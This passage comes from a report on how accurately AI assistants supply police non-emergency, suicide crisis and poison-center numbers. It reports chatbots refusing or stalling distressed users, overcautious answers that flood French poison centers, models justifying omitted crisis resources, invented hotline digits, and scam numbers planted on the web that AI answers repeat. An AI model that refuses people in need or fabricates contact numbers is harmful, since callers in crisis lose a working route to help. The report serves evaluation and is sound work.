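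ChatGPT had first given Novak a number that had been his for many years but that he no longer used. It seemed to come from a public-records request he had made in 2016. ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't verify whether the number was current. That warning is better than nothing, but it doesn't help someone who needs the police find out whether a number still works.

When the Billings police department moved to North 26th Street, Google kept showing its old address on 27th until the police reported the error. Even after an agency updates its own website, other sites may keep the old details for years. A model that finds six old pages and one new one may give the old details because more pages have them.

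Most of the assistants Novak tried, including Claude and Gemini, refused to give him a private number. Grok also refused, even when he told it that the matter was life or death. A rule against giving out private numbers works only if the model correctly identifies whose number it is, so it wouldn't have protected Fernando, whose number Gemini presented as a pharmacy's.

### Listings that the agency doesn't control

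Maps, business directories and review sites publish phone numbers for organizations they have no connection with. An agency may not know a listing exists, and has to rely on whoever runs the site to correct it. In San Angelo and Park Ridge, the faulty listing was Google's own.

Replacing AI Overviews with more conventional sources, a popular proposal, would prevent invented numbers but not all wrong ones. Lily Ray, a search specialist quoted by Security Boulevard, argues that AI Overviews shouldn't appear for queries such as business phone numbers, where a wrong answer can be dangerous, or where Google has a more reliable source. She gives Google Maps and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and organizations, as examples. Using them would probably have helped in Salem, but the San Angelo listing was a conventional source of this kind, and it sent people to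 the finance department for at least seven weeks.

Wrong listings can also be a nuisance for ordinary businesses. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) mentions a Reddit user who said an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to an unrelated client of his.

### Planted numbers

Some wrong numbers are deliberate. Gizmodo points out that scammers were planting fake customer service numbers in ordinary Google search results for years before AI answers existed.

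Alex Rivlin, a business owner, called a number from a Google AI Overview to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise. He gave his credit card details to the person who answered, and unauthorized charges followed. According to Android Authority, other users reported scam numbers for Southwest and British Airways. One of them said the British Airways result was corrected within three months of being reported. Google said it had taken action against some of the numbers.

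The security company Aurascape found AI Overviews that gave several fraudulent numbers for the airline Emirates, with booking instructions. The model had accurately repeated what scammers put on the web. Aurascape's lead researcher said this was "not the model hallucinating a random phone number." Checking a number against its source page therefore won't catch planted numbers, because the digits will match.

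Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a system that detected active scam campaigns against 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel sites and banks. Thousands of new posts appear every day, some on government and university websites, and AI tools keep drawing on archived copies after a site deletes the original. An assistant that trusts every page on a government domain could therefore pick up a scammer's number. Accepting only the agency's own contact page would be safer.

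Scammers also write the numbers with emojis and unusual characters that models can read but filters miss. A product that strips unapproved phone numbers from its replies would first have to convert these characters to ordinary digits.

When the researchers reported their findings, Google classed misleading AI answers as outside its program for security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary from one query to the next. A police department could get the same response if it complained about a wrong number that appears in only some replies.

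None of these accounts involves a fake police line. That may be because there is little money in one, since people don't expect to pay when they call the police. Planted numbers are good evidence of how easily false information on the web gets into assistants' answers, but they are probably weak evidence of how often someone looking for the police gets a wrong number.

### The right agency and the wrong desk

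An assistant can find the right agency's website and still choose a line that doesn't do what the caller needs. This seems to have happened in Deschutes County, and it could easily happen with the two police numbers on the Billings website. It is probably the hardest error for a caller to notice, because they may well hear the right agency's name in the voicemail greeting.

Testers can also miss this error, because they may call an office line during working hours, reach a clerk and record the number as correct.

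### Incidents, not a rate

Three of these cases, in Billings, Salem and Deschutes County, concern AI answers or recent searches for police lines in the United States. That is very few for a country with 5,748 answering points, but nobody knows how many others went unreported. The total could be about 12 places if a quarter of such problems became public, or about 100 if only 3% did, and neither estimate seems unreasonable.

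A count of news stories can't show whether one in ten answers is wrong or one in ten thousand. Many errors must go unnoticed, because a disconnected number has no owner to complain and a business that gets two odd calls a month will probably not work out why. The Salem error might never have reached a national magazine if the man whose phone kept ringing had not been married to an AI researcher. Reporters also have no reason to cover the searches that work.

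The American cases also seem to date from 2025, and assistants have changed a lot since then. The calls to Fernando show that the problem still existed in the autumn of 2026, but not whether it had become rarer.

The two closest academic studies tested how well chatbots recommend local resources, but neither measured how often phone numbers were wrong, and both used models that are now very old. *Use of large language model-based chatbots in managing the rehabilitation concerns* tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard in February 2024 on questions from stroke survivors and their caregivers in Singapore. Both chatbots got satisfactory grades for accuracy in 22 of 30 cases. Their explanations were mostly sound, and the main problems were in the local resources they listed. ChatGPT named a support group that didn't exist, and Bard invented a financial aid scheme. *Charting a Path to the Quintuple Aim*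 found that ChatGPT could recommend relevant housing, transport and food programs in Philadelphia, though some entries had no phone number or link.

The closest thing to a direct count of wrong numbers is *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive. It covers companies, not police, and counts a number as wrong if it isn't on the company's customer service page, even though the number might still reach the company.

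### What the cases mean for each view

The cases are more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating how often errors occur. The table gives a rough, untested judgment of whether each of three checks would stop each kind of error.

| Cause of the wrong number | Comparing the digits with the cited page | Searching only official sites | Having an editor phone the number |
|---|---|---|---|
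| Digits from memory | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| Similar names | No | No | Usually |
| Old page | No | Sometimes | Until the next change |
| Outside listing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planted number | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Wrong desk | No | No | Yes, if the editor asks about hours |

The right number was usually online, which should encourage people who favor the live web. In Billings it was a little further down the page, and Deschutes County publishes its dispatch number on its own site. The search tool or the model picked the wrong number, and a better product could fix that. Still, these cases are strong evidence against showing whatever number a general summary produces. Checking the digits is easy and worth doing, but the cases suggest it removes only one kind of mistake.

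The cases support the directory view's main worry, that a wrong number can do damage nobody sees. The woman in San Angelo would have been better off with no number, because she might have kept looking or dialed 911. A phone call from an editor would also have caught more of these errors than any automatic check. However, Google's business listings are also a kind of directory, and the people affected in San Angelo and Park Ridge couldn't get an entry corrected, so a directory is only better than the web if somebody answers complaints promptly.

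A directory of these local numbers also has to exist. An assistant limited to today's directories would have avoided the mistakes in Deschutes County, Billings and Salem, but only because it would have given nobody a number.

The missing directory is also a problem for the mixed view, which has assistants search the web for non-emergency numbers. The cases show that this search needs to be stricter than the one behind a general summary, though not that searching is a bad choice. Besides matching the digits, an assistant should check that the page names the right town. Late at night, it should also avoid any line that the page lists with office hours. If that is the only non-emergency number it can find, it should give only a link to the agency's site.

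## Whether assistants give the right crisis line for where the person is

When testers outside the United States told chatbots that they were suicidal, most of the chatbots gave them American numbers. Crisis lines ought to be easier for an assistant to get right than local police lines, because many countries have one or two well-known services, and far more web pages give their numbers than give the Billings non-emergency line.

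An assistant has to identify the person's country and give the right number for it. A directory supplies only the number, so we can't judge whether models need one until we know whether their errors come from the wrong country or the wrong number.

### A scripted test of 29 chatbots

In August 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski published a test of 29 chatbots in the journal Scientific Reports. They tested 24 mental health chatbots and five general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026).

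The researchers based their script on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess suicide risk. They sent each chatbot a series of messages in which the user was very depressed at first and about to act on suicidal thoughts by the end. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, they looked for a consistent and responsible reaction, the correct emergency number, advice to contact a specialist, and a clear statement of the chatbot's limits.

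None of the 29 chatbots responded adequately. The researchers rated 15 (52%) as marginal, meaning they fell short but probably didn't raise the risk, and 14 (48%) as inadequate. These ratings are a poor measure of whether chatbots give the right phone number, because a chatbot could do so and still lose marks for not admitting that it can't handle a crisis.

Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. In Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*, Pichowicz said that wrong numbers were the most common error and that many apps listed US numbers if the user gave no location.

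Even after the researchers named the country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the right local number. If the other five of the 23 were right from the start, naming the country corrected the answers of between seven and ten chatbots, depending on whether "half" refers to the 23 or to all 29. About a dozen still gave a wrong number or none, so not knowing the location wasn't their only problem. A stored table of countries and crisis lines would have done better.

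The correct number can also be hard to determine because a country may have different lines for different needs and ages. Science in Poland lists several for Poland, including 112 for danger to life, 116 123 for people in emotional distress and 116 111 for children and adolescents. A chatbot can therefore match the country and still give the wrong line, for example by giving 116 111 to a 40-year-old. A directory that records whom each line serves can help, but unless the assistant has the person's age, it has to show both lines.

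The study covers products available by mid-2025, most of them specialized apps. Emily Haroz, a suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Scienceline that the prompts may not represent what people really write. Some people would just ask for a number.

### The Verge's test from London

In a test that The Verge published in December 2025, Hart told several chatbots that he had been struggling and was thinking of hurting himself, and asked for the number of a suicide or crisis hotline. He was in London, where the Samaritans would have been a good answer.

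Only ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate lists of UK crisis lines on the first try. When Hart used a VPN to appear to be in another country, the numbers they gave changed to match, so both were probably using his network address.

The others did worse:

- Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek gave US crisis lines. Some of them added a few international numbers or asked where he was so that they could look up local support.
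- Meta AI repeatedly replied that it couldn't help. When Hart took out the mention of self-harm, it gave him resources for Florida and the 988 website.
- Grok refused to engage because he had mentioned self-harm, but pointed him to the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). It gave a useful answer once he said where he was, though it sometimes refused and encouraged him to buy a subscription.
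- Replika, a companion app, answered his disclosure with small talk about its own name. It gave British services when he repeated the request.
- Earkick and Therachat, which offer mental health support, listed only US numbers. Ash, a similar app, gave 988.

Claude and Meta AI had access to the user's location, but neither used it when he said he was in distress. The chatbots gave suitable British services once he told them he was in the UK. Pooja Saini, a professor of suicide and self-harm prevention in Liverpool, said DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot gave useful lists of local services when told to look in Liverpool.

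Location accounted for nearly all the failures in Hart's test, but in the Polish study naming the country fixed only some of the chatbots. One likely reason is that Hart tested more of the big general-purpose assistants. Another is that British crisis lines appear in a lot of English text, so a model may have learned the Samaritans' number but not a Polish one. Nobody seems to have tested the same chatbots for both countries, which would help separate the two explanations.

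Assistants probably default to American crisis lines partly because of the language of the question. Wang and Suresh found that models usually assume US rules when someone asks in English. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent five models 2,044 messages in English from outside the United States, and the replies commonly gave American contacts.

However, they used the models through APIs and sent only the user's words, so the models had no other information about where the user was. An American number is a reasonable guess for an English speaker who hasn't named a country, as long as the reply says which country it is for. One of the five models, gpt-5-nano, often listed helplines by region instead, which is a better answer when the country is unknown.

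Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hart that resources for the wrong place could leave someone "even more dejected and hopeless". That is plausible, but none of these tests measured how often it happens. The testers weren't in crisis, and they knew where to find the right number.

### Rufus and its made-up numbers

When reporters at Futurism posed as customers threatening suicide, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, often told them to call a suicide hotline but frequently gave the wrong number. Some numbers had too many digits, including two the reporters published that have 11, one more than a US phone number. One of those two led to an automated error message.

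Rufus usually offered the right kind of help, even when the reporters used slang instead of the word "suicide". It gave the correct number, 988, in at least one conversation, but it did not give the same number every time. This suggests that the digits came from the model's memory, since software that copied them from a list would have been consistent.

Counting the digits would have blocked the numbers that were too long, but it wouldn't catch a made-up ten-digit number, which might belong to a stranger, as apparently happened with the police number in Salem. Comparing each number with a short list of approved crisis lines would catch both.

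Soon after Futurism contacted Amazon, Rufus began to answer many of these messages with what looked like a prewritten text recommending 988. Amazon said it had made updates to provide the correct hotline. In effect, Rufus now gave a single stored number instead of relying on the model's memory. This is the simplest fix, and it takes little work and is enough for customers in the United States.

### The old lifeline number

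Some answers look wrong but do little harm. For example, chatbots kept giving 1-800-273-8255 as the number for the US national suicide lifeline after 988 replaced it in July 2022.

In March 2023, Campbell, Babb and colleagues asked three chatbots how to help a suicidal friend (*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, 2025). All three gave a hotline number, but only Microsoft's Bing Chat gave 988, possibly because it could search the web. When the researchers repeated the test with newer chatbots in the summer of 2024, the replies emphasized 988 more.

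Other testers also got the old number from ChatGPT. PsyPost reports that when the research organization RAND studied three chatbots, ChatGPT consistently gave the old number. An interviewer for Crisis Now got it from ChatGPT's voice mode. Old web pages are probably the cause, as with the eating disorders help line that closed.

The consequences are very different, though, because the old lifeline number still works. Hart's article lists it at the end as an alternative to 988, which makes sense because 988 calls originally went through a toll-free number.

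An American who dials the old number should therefore reach the right service, so the answer is outdated but isn't a wrong referral. Its harm *W* in the earlier cost model would be close to zero. However, 988 is easier to remember and also takes texts, and a call to the old number may still go to a center chosen by area code.

A test that accepts only 988 would put 1-800-273-8255, which still connects a person in Billings to a crisis counselor, in the same category as the numbers Rufus made up. It makes more sense to judge an answer by whom the person would reach, because the age of a number is a poor measure of how much harm it does. Someone in London who is given 988 has a current number for a service in another country.

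Companies should still correct the old number. Giving it is harmless while it works, but if the lifeline ever switched it off, models that had learned it from old pages would keep giving it, which would be dangerous because callers in crisis couldn't get through.

### Which failures the companies have fixed

Nobody seems to have repeated the London test on the same products in 2026. The evidence that companies have fixed these failures comes mainly from their own statements and from two studies designed for other purposes.

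Three psychologists scored the crisis features of six mental health apps, including Ash, Earkick and Replika, on iPhones between December 2025 and January 2026 (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026, *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*). An app could earn up to four points for adapting to the user's location and language, and none averaged more than two. The scores don't depend on whether the crisis line numbers are correct. Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, which makes its own mental health chatbot.

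The second is a March 2026 test of five models, reported in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent each model 30 prompts about suicide, each 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API. They recorded whether the reply answered the question, not whether its phone numbers were right for the user's location. But in one prompt, a user having suicidal thoughts asked for advice, which is fairly close to what Hart wrote.

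The table combines these results with what Hart and Futurism found when they tried again.

| Product | Original failure | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Refused, then gave resources for Florida | Gave local resources when Hart tried again; app answered the request for advice 90 times out of 100 in March 2026 |
| Claude | Gave US lines in London | Anthropic now describes a banner with local lines; no retest from London |
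| Grok | Refused and pointed to IASP | App answered the request for advice 0 times out of 100 in March 2026 |
| Replika | Ignored the first message | No location-based resources, according to Knysh and Pohrebniak |
| Ash | Gave 988 in London | Added a pop-up with local lines, but the reply still gave 988 |
| Earkick | Gave only US numbers on the web | iPhone app adapts to the user's location |
| Rufus | Made up numbers | Often gave a prewritten message with 988 |
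| Character.AI, DeepSeek, Therachat | Gave US lines in London | Apparently no retest |

The evidence for Meta's fix is the most convincing because it comes from two separate tests. The company blamed a technical glitch, which is consistent with how quickly the problem disappeared.

Grok seems to have changed little. Cantor and colleagues' examples of indirect replies include one that declines to help and points to IASP, much as Grok did in London, though they don't say which model wrote it. The link can still help, because IASP sends people on to Find A Helpline, but someone in crisis has to open that second site and choose a country before seeing a number.

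The evidence on Earkick supports what its cofounder told Hart, that the web version was deliberately minimal and gave US contacts when it had no location. The results for Replika conflict. Hart got British services on his second try, but the psychologists found nothing local. This may be because Replika's replies vary between conversations.

There is better evidence that models have improved at responding to distress in general. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). That improvement matters more than any phone number, but a much safer conversation can still end with a number for the wrong country.

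### Whether the good answers came from a directory

The two correct answers in London are weak evidence that the assistants used ThroughLine's directory. OpenAI and Google have both hired ThroughLine, but it isn't clear that either company was using the directory by December 2025. Claude gave US lines even though Anthropic had probably hired ThroughLine by around then. A model that has the right country could also produce the Samaritans' number from its training data.

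A better comparison is between Ash's reply and its pop-up. Knysh and Pohrebniak report that Ash sends users to Find A Helpline, ThroughLine's public site, which listed at least three services once the user chose a country. So a directory very likely did better than the model in the same conversation. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the pop-up may have had a location that the model didn't.

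Companies publish too little for outsiders to tell whether an assistant will give the right crisis line for a person's location. Cantor and colleagues report that Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, publish the standing instructions for their chat apps, while Meta and OpenAI don't. Even published instructions may not mention a separate system that adds a banner.

A tester can also send the same question to a model through its app and its API. If only the app gives the right Polish crisis line, something in the app must explain the difference, but that could be a web search or simply the user's location. Similarly, changing the country with a VPN shows that the product uses location, but not where it gets the number.

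A shared mistake would be stronger evidence. If an assistant gives the same wrong number as ThroughLine's directory, and almost every other source has the right one, the assistant probably copied the directory's entry. Mapmakers have long added streets that don't exist so that they can recognize copies. A directory shouldn't plant false crisis numbers, but it could use distinctive wording in its descriptions of services.

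Checking the numbers that assistants give would be much easier if companies disclosed their sources. Cantor and colleagues also suggest that companies offer researchers a stable version of their consumer products to test. A company can change the source of the numbers in its ordinary app without telling anyone, so last month's test may not apply to the current product.

### What the tests mean for each view

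Nearly half of the chatbots in the Polish study failed to give the right number even when given the country, and Rufus gave made-up numbers. These errors are the best evidence for the directory view, because copying from a maintained list would prevent nearly all of them.

But a directory alone wouldn't have prevented the most common failure, which was giving American numbers to people in other countries. Knysh and Pohrebniak found that Wysa, Flourish, Ash and Youper could adjust their content by country but didn't detect the local hotline automatically. Apps that rely on an outside site for crisis lines also lose them if the site goes down, and none of the six apps made crisis resources available offline.

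There is much less evidence about live web search, because most of these tests didn't record whether a chatbot had searched. Bing's answer in 2023 suggests that search can help when a number has recently changed. The app Youper used the web badly, giving people in crisis shortened links that they couldn't tap or copy. One link led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another set off a browser security warning. Supporters of web search instead want the assistant to read the page and give the person the number.

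Under the mixed view, the assistant also takes crisis lines from a directory, so it gives the same answer as under the strict view unless the directory has no entry. The tests support the mixed view's rule that the assistant should find out which country the person is in before looking for a number. They don't show whether the fallback, searching official pages, would find good crisis lines in countries the directory doesn't cover.

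Model memory is probably good enough for 988 when the person is known to be in the United States, and perhaps for the Samaritans in Britain. Companies have little reason to rely on it for less well-known lines. When a checked entry is available, a company gains almost nothing by having the model recall the digits, even though today's best models are much stronger than most of the chatbots in these tests and may recall many more numbers.

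## Whether assistants refer people too little or too much

Even an assistant that has every correct number must decide when to give one. It can refer people by default, giving a number to anyone who might need the service, but this produces needless referrals. It can instead judge first whether they need the service, which leads to missed referrals, where someone who needed a service isn't told how to reach one.

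Recent evidence suggests that assistants refer people both too little and too much. In simulated conversations about suicide, models often recognize the crisis but omit help that a clinician would have offered. In France, poison centers complain that AI answers are prompting thousands of anxious people to call them, including some who ask whether they can eat an old yogurt.

### What models leave out in a crisis

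Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. In 299 of the conversations the user sends one message, and in nearly all the others three. The scoring works like this:

1. For each conversation, a clinician settles on 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for a good reply. A model drafted most of them, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own.
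2. The clinician gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, according to how much it matters in that conversation.
3. The model under test writes all the assistant's replies. Three other AI judges check the last one against each criterion, and the majority decides.
4. The model's score is the share of the total weight that its reply earned.

The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, so the criteria are possible to meet.

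In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, its reply still missed at least one action that the clinician had specified under resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst. The AI judges don't seem to have been too harsh, because on a smaller set that clinicians also graded, the rate was 38.0% according to the clinicians and 38.6% according to the judges.

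A model can miss one action and still offer help. Rein and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 of these conversations for any route to human help. In 77%, the model named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 18%, the final reply gave no route, including 5.5% where the model gave none at any point. In the rest of that 18%, the model had given a route earlier, so the person could have scrolled up to find it.

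The replies that met every resource criterion probably included a route to help. If they did, about 6% of all recognized conversations ended without one and about 2% never had one. These figures are far less alarming than 35.3%, though 2% is still a lot of people for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

These figures leave out the roughly 32% of conversations in which a model missed at least one criterion for recognizing the crisis. Some of those replies probably failed on a technicality, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the person's distress or can simply respond to it. Others must have missed the crisis altogether, and the sample of 200 can't show how many of those people were given a phone number anyway.

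DistressBench also can't measure whether a service suits the person's country. Its resource criteria are written for American services, so a model that gave 988 to everyone could score well, even though giving American numbers to people elsewhere was the most common failure in the tests from London and Poland. Because the researchers didn't use the companies' own apps, a banner like the one in Claude's app would not have counted.

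The study also doesn't measure needless referrals. Every user in it is in some kind of trouble, so adding another phone number carries little risk of lowering a model's score. Longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher. The top-scoring model wrote a median of 747 words, which someone in crisis may not read, compared with 320 for the whole group. Adjusting for length would drop that model from first place to seventh.

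### When the model thinks no referral is needed

A model may leave out a crisis line because it judges that the person doesn't need one. Rein and colleagues tested this by showing 22 of the models pairs of replies to the same conversation, in which the model's own reply had failed a criterion and the other reply met it. The models could usually tell which reply met the criterion when they were told what it was, but they mostly preferred their own when they weren't told. When the criterion was about resources, the models argued outright in 39.4% of their explanations that the omission was right.

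A model that gives this reason has recognized the crisis but sets a higher threshold for referral than the clinician did. The experiment can't show which threshold is right, but there is some reason to doubt the models. Their overall scores rose only from 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when the user was acting on it. If models left out resources only when the need was low, their replies should have improved more as the need grew.

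Safety filters can also block replies to users who need a referral. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of the conversations. The rate was 34.2% in those where the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. An empty reply is a missed referral, but a test that checks only for harmful answers would count it as a pass.

Today's models clearly mention services far more readily than ChatGPT did in 2023. That year, John Ayers and colleagues asked it 23 public health questions, on subjects such as addiction and violence, and it referred people to a specific resource in only about 22% of its answers. The questions weren't the same as those in DistressBench, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

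A reply that refers someone to help can still be harmful. In its August 2026 simulations, Transluce measured dozens of models on 14 behaviors related to mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic sent it anonymized patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic. According to Axios, most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appeared in the same reply, so a model might urge someone to seek support and then write the note.

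That reply would count as a success in a tally of referrals. It improves on older models, which were more likely to supply the harmful material without mentioning help. But lowering the threshold for showing 988 would do nothing about the note. It also wouldn't help when the model treats the request as only a writing task, because the threshold applies only after the model detects possible distress.

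### The French poison centers

The best-documented case of needless referrals comes from France, which has eight poison centers. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report of November 26, cites Jérôme Langrand, who directs the Paris center. He said calls rose abruptly, at times by more than 100%, starting on July 23, when Google introduced its AI Overviews in France. In at least half of the calls, people mention consulting Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologize for calling about something that seems harmless to them, but explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number.

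Nurses in Paris described one caller who asked about yogurt a day past its date and another who had found a slug in a salad. Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, adds the example of a pancake left out of the refrigerator.

The table gives the reported increases. AI Overviews launched on July 22 or 23, so the figures for July and August include three weeks before the launch. The third column gives an estimate of the increase after the launch, assuming calls were normal until then.

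| Center | Reported rise, July and August | Estimated rise after the launch | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% | 118% | 140% |
| Bordeaux | 51% | 77% | None |
| Lyon | 33% | 50% | None |
| Toulouse | 22% | 33% | 250 to 300 calls a day, up from about 100 |

The later figures are less certain. Katharina Von Fabeck, who directs the Marseille center, told AFP that it was recently at 140%, but Korvaul describes this as a daily peak. The Toulouse figure comes from Korvaul and would mean that calls there had at least doubled since the summer, which is possible but surprising.

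There is better evidence that the centers are strained than there is for the cause. Von Fabeck said that Marseille gets 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m. and that one person covers the night. Staff must also spend time coding every call. In Paris, pharmacy and medical students are helping, and two doctors have quit.

The Marseille center has a single line, which hospital doctors also use. A doctor treating a patient in a coma may need advice about an antidote at once, but now has to wait behind people asking about leftovers. Von Fabeck warned that the wait could have serious consequences for such patients, though AFP reports no case in which a delay harmed anyone.

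### Whether AI caused the rise

The timing of Google's launch fits the sudden rise that July. GESTE's *Déploiement d’AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026), a press release from French online publishers, dates the launch to July 22, one day earlier than Langrand does. The launch can explain the rise because it put AI answers in front of people who had never looked for them. ChatGPT can't easily explain it, since it had been available in France for years. Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026) describes the rollout as gradual, which would also help explain why the numbers kept climbing after August.

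AI summaries could plausibly lead to more calls because people open fewer web pages. GESTE cites a randomized experiment in which clicks through to websites fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared. Someone who would once have opened a page about expired yogurt and been reassured may now read a cautious summary and call the number in it.

Summer is a weaker explanation. AFP doesn't give the baseline for its percentages, so the centers may have compared July and August with quieter months. But seasonal poisonings are probably too few to matter much. In Belgium, plants, mushrooms, insects and pool products together made up about 7% of the year's exposure calls, according to Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026). Even if those calls doubled, the total would rise by only about 7%. The centers were also still overwhelmed in late November.

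Callers' reports are useful but hard to interpret. If calls have doubled, half of them are extra, which happens to match Langrand's estimate of the share of callers who mention AI. But his estimate is an impression rather than a count. Someone who used Google only to find the center's number may also say they consulted Google, and some people who asked ChatGPT first would have called anyway. In Marseille, calls were up 78% in July and August, so about 44% of them were extra. In Toulouse only 18% of calls were extra, so if half the callers there also mentioned AI, most of those who did would have called anyway.

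Of the countries compared, Belgium fits the French account least well. AI Overviews launched there in March 2025 (Tucker, 2026, *Google AI Overview Launches in France*), yet exposure calls to the Belgian center rose by only 1.33% that year. Requests for information, which presumably include questions about whether a yogurt is safe to eat, have been gradually falling. The center nevertheless describes calls prompted by AI platforms as notable, and says that some were very pertinent referrals while others involved no risk of poisoning.

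So an AI summary at the top of the search page doesn't necessarily cause a surge in calls to a poison center. Google's summaries may have become more cautious between March 2025 and July 2026, or may give the French numbers more readily than the Belgian one. France also got Google's conversational AI Mode on the same day as the summaries. AI answers probably account for much of the French rise, but their exact share is uncertain. The centers already code every call, so they could find out with little extra work by adding a field for what prompted it.

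### Why poison specialists still want people to call

Poison specialists strongly object to having assistants judge whether an exposure is dangerous, which would be the obvious remedy if the French calls are needless. In Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, the toxicologist Craig Smollin says that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure." The risk depends on the person's age and weight, the dose, the timing and the exact product, and people often don't think to mention all of these.

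Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a pregnant woman who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform advised her to call the Poison Help line instead of trying to assess the risk itself. She reached the New Jersey poison center within minutes, and its specialists considered the medicine, the stage of her pregnancy and her other circumstances before advising her. The center's managing director, Bruce Ruck, points out that the most important fact may emerge only when a specialist asks.

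The account omits the platform's name and what the specialists recommended. Even if she turned out to be in no danger, the referral was good, because neither she nor the assistant could have known that. For the same reason, not every call that ends in reassurance should be counted as needless.

The Belgian center gets many questions about products and doses that aren't toxic, and says that reassuring these callers prevents unnecessary visits to a family doctor or an emergency room. A ten-minute phone call is much cheaper than a hospital visit. University of Arizona's *New RAND Study Shows U.S. Poison Centers Save the Nation Billions* (2026) reports an estimate that American centers save $3.1 billion a year in medical costs and lost productivity. That total covers all calls, so we can't use it to work out the value of calls about harmless exposures, but it is a reason not to drive callers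 away carelessly.

Some people have also relied on a chatbot when they should have asked a specialist. UVA Health describes a man in Washington state who was trying to cut table salt from his diet. ChatGPT told him sodium bromide was a good substitute, and he ended up in the hospital with bromide poisoning. He didn't know his question involved poisoning, so ChatGPT would have had to refer him without being asked.

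One poison center in Arizona has the opposite complaint from the French. KWCD Country, a radio station's website, reports that calls to Banner Health's center have fallen sharply while cases that put patients in the hospital have risen by about 50%, and attributes this to people asking AI first. The evidence is weak, because the site gives few details and Medical Xpress (2024) was already reporting that American poison cases were becoming more severe. But it is quite possible that AI adds harmless calls in one place and prevents necessary ones in another, depending on whether its answers are alarming or reassuring.

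### What the centers have asked for

If the French centers publicly ask for fewer calls, they could put off the wrong people. Those who worry about wasting a doctor's time might not call even when they should, while those who panic easily might call anyway. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются*, reports that doctors are afraid to talk people out of calling in case they miss a real poisoning. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, stresses that the centers' warning shouldn't deter anyone who really suspects a poisoning.

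The centers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the calls without turning people away. According to Noovo Info, they are considering fuller information on their websites and a recorded greeting that suggests that people without symptoms call back during working hours. The Belgian center has changed its site, but it is too early to tell whether that worked. On October 14 the French centers' association asked the health ministry for 2 million euros a year, and the ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions.

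The greeting is risky because some poisons take hours to cause symptoms, and a caller who has swallowed one may feel fine and hang up.

The centers also want AI products to stop recommending a call to them in every case. A doctor who researches AI at the Paris public hospitals has written to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude to ask them to improve their answers. None had replied by November 26. Korvaul attributes the cautious answers to the companies' fear of legal liability, which is plausible, but no company has confirmed it. Laws that require referrals in some situations also encourage cautious answers.

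Advice from poison centers may have contributed to excessive referrals. The California system's rule of thumb is that anyone whose question starts with "My child ate…" or "Is this toxic?" should call first. A model that applied this literally would tell the parents of a child who had eaten a slug to call first. Training text presumably contains much advice like this, written when few people would read it right after a child swallowed something.

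### Setting the threshold

Whether an assistant should refer someone depends on how likely they are to need the service and how much harm each mistake would do. If *M* is the harm of a missed referral and *N* the harm of a needless one, referring is better when the chance that the person needs the service is above *N* / (*M* + *N*). If a missed referral does 99 times as much harm as a needless one, the assistant should refer anyone with more than a 1% chance of needing the service.

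Lowering the threshold for referral sends more of the people who need help to it, but each further step adds fewer of them and more needless calls. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about something they or their children have swallowed. In 100 cases the danger looks likely, and 30 of those people need a poison center. Another 200 cases look doubtful, and 10 of those people need one. The other 700 look harmless, but one of those people needs one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for any assistant that can sort the questions by risk at all.

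| Who gets the number | Calls | Needed | Needless | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cases | 100 | 30 | 70 | 11 |
| Likely and doubtful cases | 300 | 40 | 260 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 41 | 959 | 0 |

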